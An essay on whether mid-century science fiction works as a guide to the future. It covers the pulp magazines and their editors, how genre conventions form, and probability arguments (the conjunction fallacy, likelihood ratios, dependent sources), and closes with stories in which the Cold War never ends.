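# Science Fiction as a Guide to the Future: Genre Conventions and Forecasting

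## What mid-century science fiction was and why people treat it as foresight

Science fiction is fiction about imagined science and technology and how they affect people, and much of it is set in the future. It became a genre in the United States between 1926 and about 1950, with its own name, magazines and loyal readers. Its writers reused a small set of settings, which by mid-century included an endless Cold War, the ruins after a nuclear war, fighter combat in space and galactic empires. Film and television brought these settings to people who had never read the magazines, and many of those people now draw on them when they picture the future.

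Some people go further and treat the stories as foresight. In *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future*, the novelist Ken Liu (2026) calls the genre's record of accurate prediction "abysmal", yet observes that "science fiction tells us our future" remains the defining view of it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction* says the public's most common misconception about the genre is that it is a literature of prediction, and adds that very few writers ever claimed it was. The founder of the genre's first magazine was one of the few who did.

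### The magazines and their editors

Hugo Gernsback, a publisher of radio and popular-science magazines, launched *Amazing Stories* in April 1926. It was the first magazine to print only science fiction, according to Michigan Public's *Before sci-fi was everywhere, this pioneering magazine championed 'scientifiction'* (2026). Gernsback called the genre "scientifiction" and filled part of the first issue with reprints of Jules Verne, H. G. Wells and Edgar Allan Poe.

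In *The Popular Tradition of Science Fiction Criticism, 1926-1980*, the critic Gary Westfahl (1999) reconstructs Gernsback's recipe for a story from his editorials. A story needed an adventure to entertain the general public, real science to teach the young, and a detailed account of a possible invention, which might give working inventors ideas. Gernsback repeated this month after month in a magazine with a circulation above 100,000. He lost control of it in 1929, but rivals had noticed his success, and *Astounding Stories* followed in 1930. Most of the rivals were "pulps", cheap fiction magazines named for their coarse paper. They had little competition from books. American Heritage's *Astounding Story*, a memoir by a reader who was eleven in 1931, puts the American output of science fiction books at one or two a year.

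John W. Campbell, a physics graduate who had made his name writing space adventures, did more than any other editor after Gernsback to shape the genre. He edited *Astounding* from 1937 until his death in 1971, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Campbell, John W, Jr* records. According to the Library of America, he expected his writers to learn the science they used and to treat its social and political effects realistically. Westfahl says Campbell taught them to start from a new idea, reason from it to a complete imagined world, and let the plot grow out of that world. The resulting stories can look much like forecasts because readers can follow the reasoning from premise to society.

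Fans call the years from 1938 to 1946 the Golden Age. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Golden Age of SF* notes that most of the genre's themes took their modern shape then, in stories that a handful of mostly very young writers wrote for a fairly small American readership. Literariness' *Science Fiction* (2025) adds that until 1950 a fan could read every magazine and book in the field, and authors could keep up with one another's work.

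That closeness ended in the 1950s. Two new magazines, *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* and *Galaxy*, broke *Astounding*'s dominance, and paperback and hardcover publishers, film studios and television producers entered the market. Campbell's 1938 story "Who Goes There?", about an alien loose in an Antarctic research station, was filmed in 1951 as *The Thing*. The larger market attracted some better writers, but also hacks who mechanically reworked the themes of the 1940s.

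Readers now sum up the period by its "Big Three" writers. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists them as Robert Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and A. E. van Vogt, the leading new writers of Campbell's early years. The usual list today has Arthur C. Clarke in van Vogt's place, according to *The Big Three* in The Obelisk. Heinlein was a former American naval officer. Asimov, born in Russia and raised in Brooklyn, trained as a chemist and taught biochemistry. Clarke, an Englishman, worked on radar during the war and in 1945 published a technical paper on communications satellites.

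Credentials like these gave them a standing that few novelists have. In *Space-age Odysseus*, a Times Higher Education reviewer wrote that Clarke's non-fiction "must compel respect" because he had so often been right about the near future. During the 1969 Moon landing, the broadcaster Walter Cronkite presented Clarke and Heinlein to American viewers as authorities of a sort. According to Dilettante Army's *Tomorrows That Never Were*, they said no when asked whether any detail of the landing had surprised them.

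### How a convention forms

Suppose a writer in 1935 wants to set a murder story in a mining town on the Moon. Readers have never seen such a place, so the writer has to explain how the town keeps its air in, how the miners got there and who pays them. In a short magazine story, this leaves fewer pages for the murder. The writer settles on a glass dome, and readers like it. A year later, another writer who wants a lunar town needs only the words "under the dome" before getting on with the plot. After twenty such stories, readers take the dome for granted, and a writer who thinks miners would more sensibly live underground has to explain why there is no dome.

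A genre convention is a setting, device or plot that writers reuse because readers already know it and it makes stories work. Each use makes the convention easier to use again and the alternatives harder, and nobody involved has to ask whether it is likely. Critics call the whole shared stock of conventions the "megatext", which an essay in Dilettante Army describes as a body of "established moves or reading protocols" that people learn by reading hundreds of stories. The same essay quotes the novelist and critic Thomas Disch, who thought science fiction writers had a tacit duty to create "a kind of consensual future".

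By 1971, science fiction's imagined future was settled enough for the editor Donald Wollheim to outline its plot. In Westfahl's summary, the plot begins with great troubles in the near future, continues with human expansion across the galaxy and contact with alien life, and ends with an approach to God. The stories also made less visible assumptions about society. *We Weren't Kidding*, a Virginia Tech thesis on the stories in *Astounding* during the 1940s, concludes that the writers extrapolated technology but left American society unchanged, with private enterprise as the way to succeed.

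A small field where everyone reads everyone else is close to ideal for this kind of copying. Twenty stories with domes in them may therefore reflect one writer's guess, copied in the other nineteen.

### Depiction, prediction and forecast

The lunar town also helps to separate three things that people run together when they say that science fiction "predicted" something.

When a novel shows ten thousand miners in a domed town on the Moon going on strike in 2060, that is a depiction, and the novelist is claiming nothing about the real 2060. If the same novelist seriously tells an interviewer that people will one day live and work on the Moon, that is a prediction, but it can never be shown to be wrong because it has no date. A forecast adds a date and a probability, such as a 2 percent chance that at least 1,000 people will be living on the Moon on 1 January 2060. A count on that day would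 show whether the event happened, but not whether 2 percent was the right figure. With several hundred such forecasts, one can check whether events given a 2 percent chance happen about one time in fifty.

The 2 percent does not come from the novel. The novelist may have chosen the Moon because strikers there cannot leave and the owners control the air, which makes the ending tense. The year 2060 may have been chosen because it sounded far enough away. A reader who finishes the book feeling that lunar towns are coming has added both the prediction and the confidence in it.

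### The case for foresight

In his first editorial for *Amazing Stories*, Hugo Gernsback declared that Poe, Verne, Wells and others "have proved themselves real prophets" (reproduced in Boing Boing's *Hugo Gernsback's introduction to the first issue of Amazing Stories, 1926*, 2016). As proof, he cited the submarine in *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*, which he said Verne had predicted "almost down to the last bolt". This is poor proof because Verne published the novel in 1870, and working submarines had existed since at least the eighteenth century, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points out.

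Gernsback also found predictions where the writers had probably intended none. Wells's story "The Crystal Egg" is about a shopkeeper who can see Mars in a piece of crystal. Westfahl (1992), in *The Jules Verne, H.G. Wells, and Edgar Allan Poe Type of Story*, quotes Gernsback's introduction to it, which suggested that the crystal might be one of the ways another world could someday communicate with ours. Yet two months after the first issue, in *The Lure of Scientifiction*, Gernsback conceded that an author often "does not take his prediction seriously". He still thought the stories valuable, because a reader might build what they described.

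Campbell claimed, more carefully, that stories could expose problems before they arrived by working through the consequences of an innovation. Like Gernsback, he also believed that stories could influence the future. In a 1949 editorial quoted in Robert Silverberg's *Science Fiction Predicts the Future* (2026), he wrote that an attainable and desirable idea "has a chance of forcing itself into reality". But a writer can influence the future without foreseeing it, for example by inspiring an engineer.

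Clarke stated the foresight view most memorably in *Profiles of the Future*, a book of essays on the limits of technology first published in 1962. *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) transcribes the 1999 edition. Clarke begins by saying that the future cannot be predicted in any detail and that his subject is what is possible, not what is probable. He then calls a critical reading of science fiction "essential training" for anyone who wants to look more than ten years ahead. He estimates that perhaps one percent of science fiction readers would make reliable prophets, but that almost all reliable prophets will be science fiction readers or writers.

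The two halves of that claim are compatible, but the half that flatters the genre is of little practical use. Among a million readers, Clarke's figure allows at most 10,000 reliable prophets, and they can't be distinguished from the other 990,000 by their taste for the genre. Clarke gives no count of prophets. He argues that anyone with enough imagination to assess the future would be drawn to such stories. If so, reading them may be a symptom of the talent rather than training for it. Despite his disclaimers, promotional copy for *Profiles of the Future* described it as "An Amazing Forecast of The Most Probable World of Tomorrow".

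### The case against

Some science fiction editors had objected long before to treating the genre as prophecy. T. O'Conor Sloane, who took over *Amazing* in 1929, promised only instruction and amusement. Groff Conklin, introducing a 1946 anthology, wrote that science fiction "has no business claiming the robes of the prophet", and H. L. Gold, the editor of *Galaxy*, told readers in 1958 that it was "not in the prediction business". Westfahl, who collects these remarks, thinks Sloane and Gold shrank the genre's ambitions, but they may simply have been describing what they printed.

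The best-known objection came from the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, in *Introduction to The Left Hand of Darkness* (1976), which she added to her 1969 novel. "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive," Le Guin writes, and she leaves prediction to prophets, clairvoyants and futurologists. She compares a writer who extends a single trend into the future to a scientist who feeds mice huge doses of a food additive to learn what small doses do to people. The mice nearly always get cancer, she says, and strict extrapolation in fiction nearly always ends in tyranny or extinction. She presents her own novel as a thought experiment, which supposes that something is so and explores what follows. It imagines a people who are neither male nor female as a way of observing something about men and women now.

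This account is hard to dispute for *The Left Hand of Darkness* but goes too far for the whole genre, as Le Guin half admits when she grants that extrapolation is "an element in science fiction". *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, a novelist's article in Scientific American, offers a more moderate version, in which a story is both an attempt to portray a possible future and a statement about how the present feels.

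The inferences readers can draw from the stories depend on how the content came to be there, so neither side's account of what writers intend can settle the matter. Gernsback's sincerity did not make the stories accurate, and a writer with no interest in prediction could still be right, just as a farmer's diary can be good evidence about the climate even though the farmer only meant to record the day.

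John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a short note called *Science Fiction as Prediction* (1974) about how writers of old-fashioned science fiction get the world wrong. He said he liked the genre, but thought its writers made errors either because they copied each other and the first one was mistaken, or because they had to get the world wrong to tell a good story.

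McCarthy's main example is the cost of reaching the Moon. The United States spent about $50 billion on its space programme before the first Moon landing, half of it on the Apollo project. McCarthy guessed that a typical Moon voyage in 1930s fiction would have cost between $50,000 and $500,000, judging by the number of people involved and the time they took. The stories were too low by a factor of 100,000 to a million. The estimate is rough and ignores inflation, but prices rose only two- or threefold over the period. A story needs a crew small enough for a reader to know by name, so a few friends with a rocket suit it better than a large government programme. McCarthy did not mind such stories as entertainment, though he suspected that the convention "probably fooled a lot of people".

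The Moon turned out to be one of the duller possibilities writers had imagined. They preferred to give it some form of life or treacherous pits of dust, so they never showed explorers coping with boredom. McCarthy contrasts them with Willy Ley, who wrote a non-fiction book on rockets and space travel in the 1940s. Every technique Ley was sure would work did, and performed about as well as he had predicted. The comparison is a little unfair because McCarthy credits Ley on engineering and faults the novelists mostly on cost, but Ley did not have to fit his predictions to a plot.

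If McCarthy is right, a setting can fill the magazines for decades because one writer invented it and it suited a plot, whether or not anything like it is coming. Mid-century readers met endless Cold War, atomic ruins, space fighters and galactic empires hundreds of times. How much should seeing a future in many stories raise one's belief in it?

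## Why a story is weak evidence for what it depicts

Finding any given future in many stories should make us only slightly more confident in it. Writers choose events that make a good story, have to fill in details that nobody could know, and borrow heavily from one another. If this is right, the contents of science fiction depend mostly on what works in fiction and only loosely on what will happen.

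Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, gave the name "generalization from fictional evidence" to the mistake of drawing conclusions about the real world from events invented for a story. LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* traces the term to a talk he gave in 2003. He set out the argument in an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. More than half the time when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, his listeners answered by naming the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots, which prompted him to write the essay.

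People who cite a film as evidence about the future treat it more like a case from history, as though its events had happened on another planet much like Earth. They seldom believe the film itself. As Yudkowsky points out, *Terminator* viewers did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the day the machines start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as history in a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent. Someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a highly advanced traveller in a Vernor Vinge novel who does not seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realized that neither Blumenthal nor the hardware existed. The only fact available was that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that may or may not have included his real opinion about the future.

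Vinge's choice is still evidence of a kind. Its weight depends on why writers make such choices.

### Writers choose what the story needs

The novelist James Cambias writes in *Accidental Prophets and Texas Sharpshooters* that futuristic things in science fiction usually begin as metaphors or plot devices. A spaceship gets the characters to places other than Earth, and a ray gun is only a pistol with a futuristic look. The novelist Charles Stross writes in a Scientific American article about technology billionaires that authors like him are entertainers trying to earn a living, and that "any foresight is strictly coincidental". Lois McMaster Bujold told the magazine Nautilus that science fiction is useful as brainstorming, but that drama works better in fiction than sensible problem solving does.

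The preference for drama affects how change happens in stories as well as which changes happen. In *Pitfalls of Prophecy*, Westfahl (2009) describes a "Fallacy of Drama", the assumption that big changes come quickly, through one event or one person. In John Taine's 1930 novel *The Time Stream*, a society pairs off its citizens by analysing their genes until one woman announces that she wants to marry for love, and a movement forms behind her. Westfahl compares this with American attitudes to unmarried couples living together, which moved from strong disapproval in the 1950s to general acceptance by the 1970s without a heroine publicly demanding it, a kind of change that a novelist would have trouble turning into a plot.

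In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that if people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films, television and novels, they will overrate futures that make good stories, because those futures feel familiar. He called this good-story bias. As an example, he asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with no other civilization to replace it. That may be much more probable than human heroes driving off an invasion of monsters or robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Few people film it, so it comes to seem far-fetched. Bostrom suggested that people who suspect they have this bias might give more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

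Bostrom did not measure the bias, and he called the research on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. His remedy also needs care, because a reader in 1938 who discounted every exciting possibility would have discounted the atomic bomb. The bias justifies removing whatever confidence came from fiction, but not discounting other evidence for a dramatic future.

Some writers research their subjects thoroughly, which is a good reason not to dismiss their choices as showmanship. Nevil Shute, an aeronautical engineer for many years, treated metal fatigue as a danger to aircraft in his 1948 novel *No Highway*, and metal fatigue caused several crashes soon afterwards. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction attributes such successes to good research. Cambias makes a similar point about Arthur C. Clarke, who had friends in the American and Russian space programmes and could use what they told him in a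 novel before other writers did.

Research makes a depiction better evidence, but only for the parts the writer researched. Shute's knowledge of aircraft is no evidence that his characters' careers or marriages are typical. Writers can also learn more from research about what could happen than about what will, and they still choose the possibility that suits the plot. Andy Weir, whose novel *The Martian* is famous for its scientific accuracy, told Nautilus that he writes "solely to entertain and for no other purpose". Anyone who wants to know about metal fatigue can read engineers' own work, which did not have to fit a plot.

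### Writers cannot leave blanks

A forecaster who does not know which of three weapons soldiers will carry can give each a probability, but a novelist has to choose one for the hero. Yudkowsky says that an author can never say "I don't know", even though a character can be ignorant. He illustrates this with a parody in which a man creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword (30 percent probability), a crowbar (20 percent) or a black discus from Stonehenge (45 percent).

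All these decisions make the story as a whole less probable. Taken as a forecast, the novel about ten thousand miners who go on strike in a domed town on the Moon in 2060 is a conjunction, a claim made of several parts. By the conjunction rule, such a claim can never be more probable than its least probable part (P(A and B) ≤ P(B)). The rule follows from counting possible futures. Every future with a domed town on the Moon is also a future with a town on the Moon, but in some futures the town has no dome.

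A story as a whole is usually much less probable than any one of its details. Suppose a story contains ten details, each with an 80 percent chance of coming true, and that they are independent, so whether one comes true doesn't affect the chances of the others. The chance that all ten come true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. For twenty details it is about 1 percent. The details of a coherent story are not really independent. A town on the Moon would almost certainly have airlocks, so adding airlocks to a story about one barely lowers the story's probability. But 80 percent is a generous estimate for a detail as specific as a strike in a particular year.

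Yudkowsky adds that people then refer to all the details by a short label, such as the title of a film, which makes them seem like a single thing. People who ask whether "the *Matrix* scenario" will happen don't feel that they are asking about dozens of things at once.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people readily break the conjunction rule. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank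 teller.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. They asked another 119 people to rate the probability of both statements on a nine-point scale, and 82 percent still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. When the first statement read "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent did so. With the original wording, 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same error. Clearer wording and statistical training evidently reduced the error, but neither eliminated it.

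Two further experiments are closer to science fiction because they were about the future. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2 percent. The other half considered an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 3.1 percent, although a Californian earthquake is only one of many possible causes of such a flood.

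Professional forecasters did no better. That July, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them working analysts, answered similar questions. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would also be suspended, and gave 0.47 percent, more than three times as high.

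Each person in the flood and Istanbul experiments saw only one version of the question, so nobody could have misread one option because of the other, and no individual contradicted themselves. The invasion of Poland probably supplied a reason for the diplomatic break that people in the first group had not thought of. Supplying such reasons is a large part of a novelist's job. Tversky and Kahneman note that an analyst can make a scenario more convincing by adding plausible causes, although additions can only make it less probable. They also observe that intuitive judgment generally favours outcomes "that make good stories".

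Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they built their problems to bring out the error, so their percentages do not measure how often people make it in daily life. They also found ways to reduce it. When asked for percentages, 65 percent of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 25 percent when students instead estimated how many men out of 100 fit each description, and to 11 percent when they also first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A reader can do the same with a novel by imagining 100 versions of 2060 and estimating how many have a town on the Moon, how many of those towns have a dome, and how many of those domed towns have miners on strike.

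Sensible readers never expected every detail to come true. They might reasonably say the lunar novel was right in outline if anyone is living on the Moon in 2060. But they should then judge how likely that outline is by itself, without letting the dome and the strikers make it seem more likely.

### What one story is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how far a story should move a belief. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here, the evidence is that a writer depicted some future, X. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of writers would depict X if it were coming and 50 percent would if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 60 divided by 50, or 1.2.

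A reader who gives X a 5 percent chance holds odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of 1.2 gives 6 to 95. That is a probability of 6 in 101, or about 6 percent, so one story raises the reader's estimate by about one percentage point.

Nobody has measured the 60 and 50 percent figures, and they would differ from one convention to another. A setting's popularity is not evidence by itself, because writers use a helpful setting whether or not it is coming. If 95 percent of writers would use it in either case, its appearance in a story would not change the odds that it was coming. For a story to be strong evidence, writers would have to avoid settings that were not coming, and they have no obvious reason to do so. If only 6 percent of them used a setting when it was not coming, against 60 percent when it was, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and a story would raise a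 5 percent belief to about 34 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to futures that writers leave out. If 60 percent of writers would depict X when it was coming and 50 percent would when it was not, then 40 percent would omit it in the first case and 50 percent in the second, a ratio of 0.8. One writer's omission would lower a 5 percent belief in X to about 4 percent. So a reader has little reason to dismiss a future because it is missing from fiction, and even less if it would have made a boring story.

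These calculations treat a story as testimony, but Le Guin defended her own novel as a thought experiment, which can teach something without reporting anything. For example, a novelist might imagine a town where the owners control the air, and work out who would have power over whom. A reader who follows the reasoning may learn that strikes in such a town would be very hard to win. That conclusion is about what would happen if people lived that way, and it has no bearing on whether anyone will build the town.

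Even a story's claim that one event would lead to another needs checking, because the author decides what happens. A strike in a novel fails if the author wants it to. Philosophers can dispute each step of a thought experiment, whereas a novelist can use a good scene to keep readers from noticing a weak step. Tversky and Kahneman take a similar view of scenarios in planning. They think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but that using them as the main way to judge probability "can be highly misleading".

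### A hundred stories are not a hundred witnesses

A single story cannot express uncertainty, but a hundred stories that differ might. If forty writers put their lunar towns under domes and sixty put them underground, a reader could take 40 percent as the genre's estimate for domes. This method would be reasonable if the writers had worked independently and had each picked settings about as often as those settings were likely to occur, but mid-century writers did neither.

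Stross says that he and his colleagues recycle existing material. He compares the genre to a large language model, an AI system trained on existing text to produce more, when much of that text came from earlier models. In a 2011 roundtable in Locus, a magazine about science fiction, one contributor says that the community goes through periods of groupthink, when its view of the future narrows, before it breaks out in new directions.

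If a hundred stories were independent and each multiplied the odds by 1.2, together they would multiply them by about 83 million, turning a 5 percent belief into a near certainty. Suppose instead that one writer chose the dome and the other ninety-nine copied it. They would have copied it whether or not domes were coming, so each of their stories has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. All hundred stories together then multiply the odds by only 1.2, which raises the belief from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

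Writers copy some things and think for themselves about others, so their stories are only partly independent sources. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows how much several sources are worth when their errors tend to go together. A set of dependent sources gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and the value of each extra source can drop very quickly.

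Suppose that *n* equally accurate sources each estimate some quantity, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The average of their estimates is then as precise as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. For a hundred sources and a correlation of 0.5, this is just under two, and adding more sources would never raise it above two. Stories are not numerical estimates, so the formula is only a rough guide to them. But if a hundred stories counted as two independent ones, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, they would raise the probability of a claim from 5 percent to about 7 percent.

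Writers might also agree because they are all looking at the same good evidence. Many stories from the late 1940s have rockets in them, and by then the German V-2 rockets that had fallen on London were well known. The V-2 gave those writers a sound reason to expect more rockets, but a reader who already knows about it should not treat each new rocket story as further evidence.

### Hits and the barn wall

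People who believe in science fiction's foresight usually point to its successes. H. G. Wells described something like the tank in a 1903 story and aerial bombing in a 1908 novel, and Robert Heinlein gave his characters pocket-sized mobile phones in *Space Cadet* (1948). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists these and many others, and calls the result "moderately impressive" but says it "proves very little". Lists of such successes are popular online. University of Warwick's *Prescience Prediction Extrapolation* gives "6 Eerily Specific Inventions Predicted in Science Fiction" as a typical title, and objects that words like "eerie" suggest some kind of sixth sense.

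Cambias calls science fiction writers "Texas Sharpshooters", after the gunman who empties his pistol at a barn wall and then paints a target around the hits. Articles about science fiction's eerie predictions leave out the misses, which include some of the genre's most familiar ideas. Cambias lists antigravity, force fields and mind-reading, which was a major theme from the 1940s to the 1970s because of John W. Campbell's interest in psychic phenomena.

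If writers imagine enough inventions, some will become real by chance. Westfahl attributes the genre's successes entirely to the law of averages, which he says has also kept many psychics in business. Suppose writers have imagined 5,000 different inventions, each with a 1 percent chance of becoming real. About fifty would become real, enough for eight articles listing six inventions each, even if no writer had foreseen anything.

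People can also stretch the definition of a correct prediction. Pulp writers of the 1930s often wrote about death rays, and some of their admirers now count military lasers as a hit. Headline writers have called Israel's Iron Dome a "force field", although it works by shooting down incoming rockets. Spaceships are another example. Jules Verne sent his travellers to the Moon from a giant cannon, and Wells sent his with an antigravity substance. Writers switched to rockets when engineers were already building them, and then, Cambias says, "we all patted ourselves on the back for predicting them". Even a real hit may be a small part of a story that is otherwise wrong. The novelist N. K. Jemisin told Nautilus that many old books got a technology right but missed how people would use it and how it would affect them.

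According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, for every correct prediction there were a dozen that were wrong, or correct only if one stretches the facts. This looks more like a figure of speech than a count. Even a real count would not show how well the writers predicted, because one correct prediction in thirteen is a poor score if the predictions were vague and a remarkable one if they were very specific. A fair test would have someone list the predictions without looking at the results, then compare the writers' score with that of ordinary people who had read the same newspapers.

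Some hits have causes other than selection. Shute's novel reflected real knowledge, and Cambias accepts that writers with good technical contacts can write about developments before the public hears of them, and that inventors sometimes build what they have read about. His best-attested example of the latter is the Taser, named after the electric rifle in the Tom Swift adventure books. He still thinks accidents are the most common source of hits. But the Taser shows that depicting a gadget can make it slightly more likely to exist, so stories may be better evidence for gadgets than for wars or empires, which inventors cannot build.

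### Which futures get considered at all

A reader could give each story the small weight it deserves and still go wrong by considering only the futures that stories have suggested. Yudkowsky thinks that using other people's imaginations does the most damage by stopping people from using their own.

Yudkowsky explains part of the problem in terms of bits of information, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking one future out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The first eight leave only four candidates, so most of the information goes into reaching a handful of candidates and very little into choosing among them. Yudkowsky calls the scenario in *The Matrix*, where machines keep human beings in capsules, a 100-bit proposition, and says that someone who begins by asking whether it will happen has skipped 98 bits of the work. The figures are rhetorical, since nobody can count the possible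 futures, but the complaint is sound. Someone who starts with that question ignores nearly every alternative and singles out this one only because somebody made a film about it.

A film also affects which questions people ask next. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or *A.I.*, two films with intelligent machines, and anyone who picks one has accepted that the future will be like one of the two. Starting from *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies and wonder who would win. They are then less likely to consider that an artificial mind could have many possible designs, or that the outcome might depend on how people build one. When brain-computer links come up, people think of the Borg, the cold cyborgs of *Star Trek*, and ask whether the future will contain Borg. Yudkowsky would rather they asked how anyone knows that such a link makes people less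 nice.

His evidence for these effects is weak. It consists mostly of his own conversations and laboratory research on priming, in which glimpsing a word influences later judgments. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce many of the best-known priming results. But the risk of overlooking a possibility does not depend on priming. A reader of *Astounding* in 1950 could have fairly weighed the likelihood of atomic ruin against that of a galactic empire without ever thinking of the shipping container, which went into service six years later and transformed world trade.

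## Futures in which the Cold War never ends

Science fiction writers missed the end of the Cold War, a much larger oversight than missing the shipping container. The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union began soon after the Second World War and ended in December 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. From at least the 1950s through the 1980s, writers imagined it continuing into the twenty-first century and sometimes much further. Most of the stories in io9's *1980s Science Fiction Where The Cold War Never Ends* date from the 1980s.

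| Work | Appeared | Takes place | The superpowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry Pournelle, CoDominium stories | From 1971 | 1990s to about 2100 | Rule Earth together without trusting each other |
| Orson Scott Card, *Ender's Game* | 1977 (story), 1985 (novel) | Undated future | Keep a truce during an alien war |
| Christopher Anvil, *The Steel, the Mist, and the Blazing Sun* | 1980 | About 200 years ahead | Fight over a ruined America |
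| *2010* (film) | 1984 | 2010 | Close to conflict while their astronauts cooperate |
| *Doctor Who*, "Warriors of the Deep" | 1984 | 2084 | Two hostile blocs divide the world |
| Greg Bear, *Eon* | 1985 | 2005 | On the brink of nuclear war |
| Brian Stableford and David Langford, *The Third Millennium* | 1985 | 2000 to 3000 | The Soviet Union lasts until 2800 |
| Norman Spinrad, *Russian Spring* | 1991 | Near future | A reformed Soviet Union outshines America |

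In Pournelle's stories, the two countries form an alliance called the CoDominium. A chronology published by Baen with one of the novels dates the founding treaties to between 1990 and 2000. The treaties outlaw military research, and the alliance's intelligence services later suppress most other science. One character remembers being told in a lecture that the treaties "did not end the basic enmity", but that both governments preferred a world with only two great powers. In *Five SF Works That Predicted a Very Different End to the Cold War* (Reactor, 2023), the critic James Davis Nicoll points out that both countries have war hawks, so the alliance can only delay the final war.

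Card had to deal with the end of the Soviet bloc while his series was still running. In the 1985 version of *Ender's Game*, a novel about children who train to fight alien invaders, the Warsaw Pact rules Eurasia "from the Netherlands to Pakistan". The real Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, dissolved in July 1991, and Author Wars' *Ender's Game* dates the revised edition to August. According to a forum answer in *Can someone please summarize what changed in the 1991 edition*, Card renamed the alliance the "Second Warsaw Pact" in some places and the "Russian Empire" in another, but left thirteen mentions of the old name. He kept the Cold War rivalry because much of the plot on Earth depends on it. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cold War*, he had to keep it in the later books too.

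Greg Bear's *Eon* begins after a limited nuclear war. A hollow asteroid arrives with libraries from a possible future, and the history books in them describe a much worse war that is about to start. *The Future History Of Eon* (2014), a blog post, notes that in one of these books the Soviet Union was losing its technological competition with the United States in the 1980s and early 1990s. Bear had noticed this technological weakness, but the Soviet Union in his novel goes to war instead of falling apart.

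Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982) sends Americans and Soviets to Jupiter together in a Soviet ship. The 1984 film keeps the mixed crew but puts the two governments on bad terms, which makes the astronauts' cooperation matter more.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes Anvil's novel as a war between the United States and the Soviet Union two hundred years in the future. Both countries have changed greatly by then. In Nicoll's summary, the Russians have a few colonies in the former America, and the Americans follow Arakal, King of the Wesdem O'Cracys, whose title is evidently a corruption of "Western democracies".

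Spinrad's *Russian Spring* had the worst timing. In the novel, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms have made the Soviet Union free and prosperous, and it joins the European Community while a militarized United States annexes part of Mexico. Greg Costikyan, reviewing it in Reason's *Prediction or Warning?*, remarked that a book is rarely "out of date before it is published". He then forecast that the formerly communist nations would "inevitably" become economic powerhouses within decades, which Poland has come much closer to doing than Russia has.

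"Endless Cold War" is a loose label for these futures. Pournelle turned the rivalry into an alliance and Spinrad reversed its moral roles, but nearly all the writers kept a powerful Soviet or Russian state. The stories can't show how common the convention was, because io9 picked only stories that used it.

### What the rivalry did for a story

A writer in 1980 could put a Soviet ship in orbit without explaining who had sent it, why its crew distrusted the Americans or what might happen if somebody fired, but a rivalry in 2040 between Brazil and a federation of African states would have needed pages of invented history. The Cold War was a convention readers already understood, like the glass dome over a lunar town, though they had learned it from newspapers instead of other stories.

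The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the Soviets a "standard bogeyman" who replaced the Nazis and the "Yellow Peril", the racist stereotype of an Asian menace in earlier fiction. In *Science Fiction and the Post-Cold War*, the critic Nader Elhefnawy explains that they were so effective because the Soviet Union had the size, industry and weapons of a superpower, and hawkish Westerners believed it wanted to impose its ideology on the world by subversion or conquest. A small skirmish could therefore seem important, even in stories with a different villain.

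Elhefnawy compares two James Bond films to show what thrillers lost when the Cold War ended. In both, the villain has a space laser that uses diamonds. The villain of *Diamonds Are Forever* (1971) uses it to auction nuclear supremacy to the superpowers, while the villain of *Die Another Day* (2002), a rogue North Korean, uses it to clear a minefield. Elhefnawy thinks the reduced stakes make the later film look like an unintentional parody.

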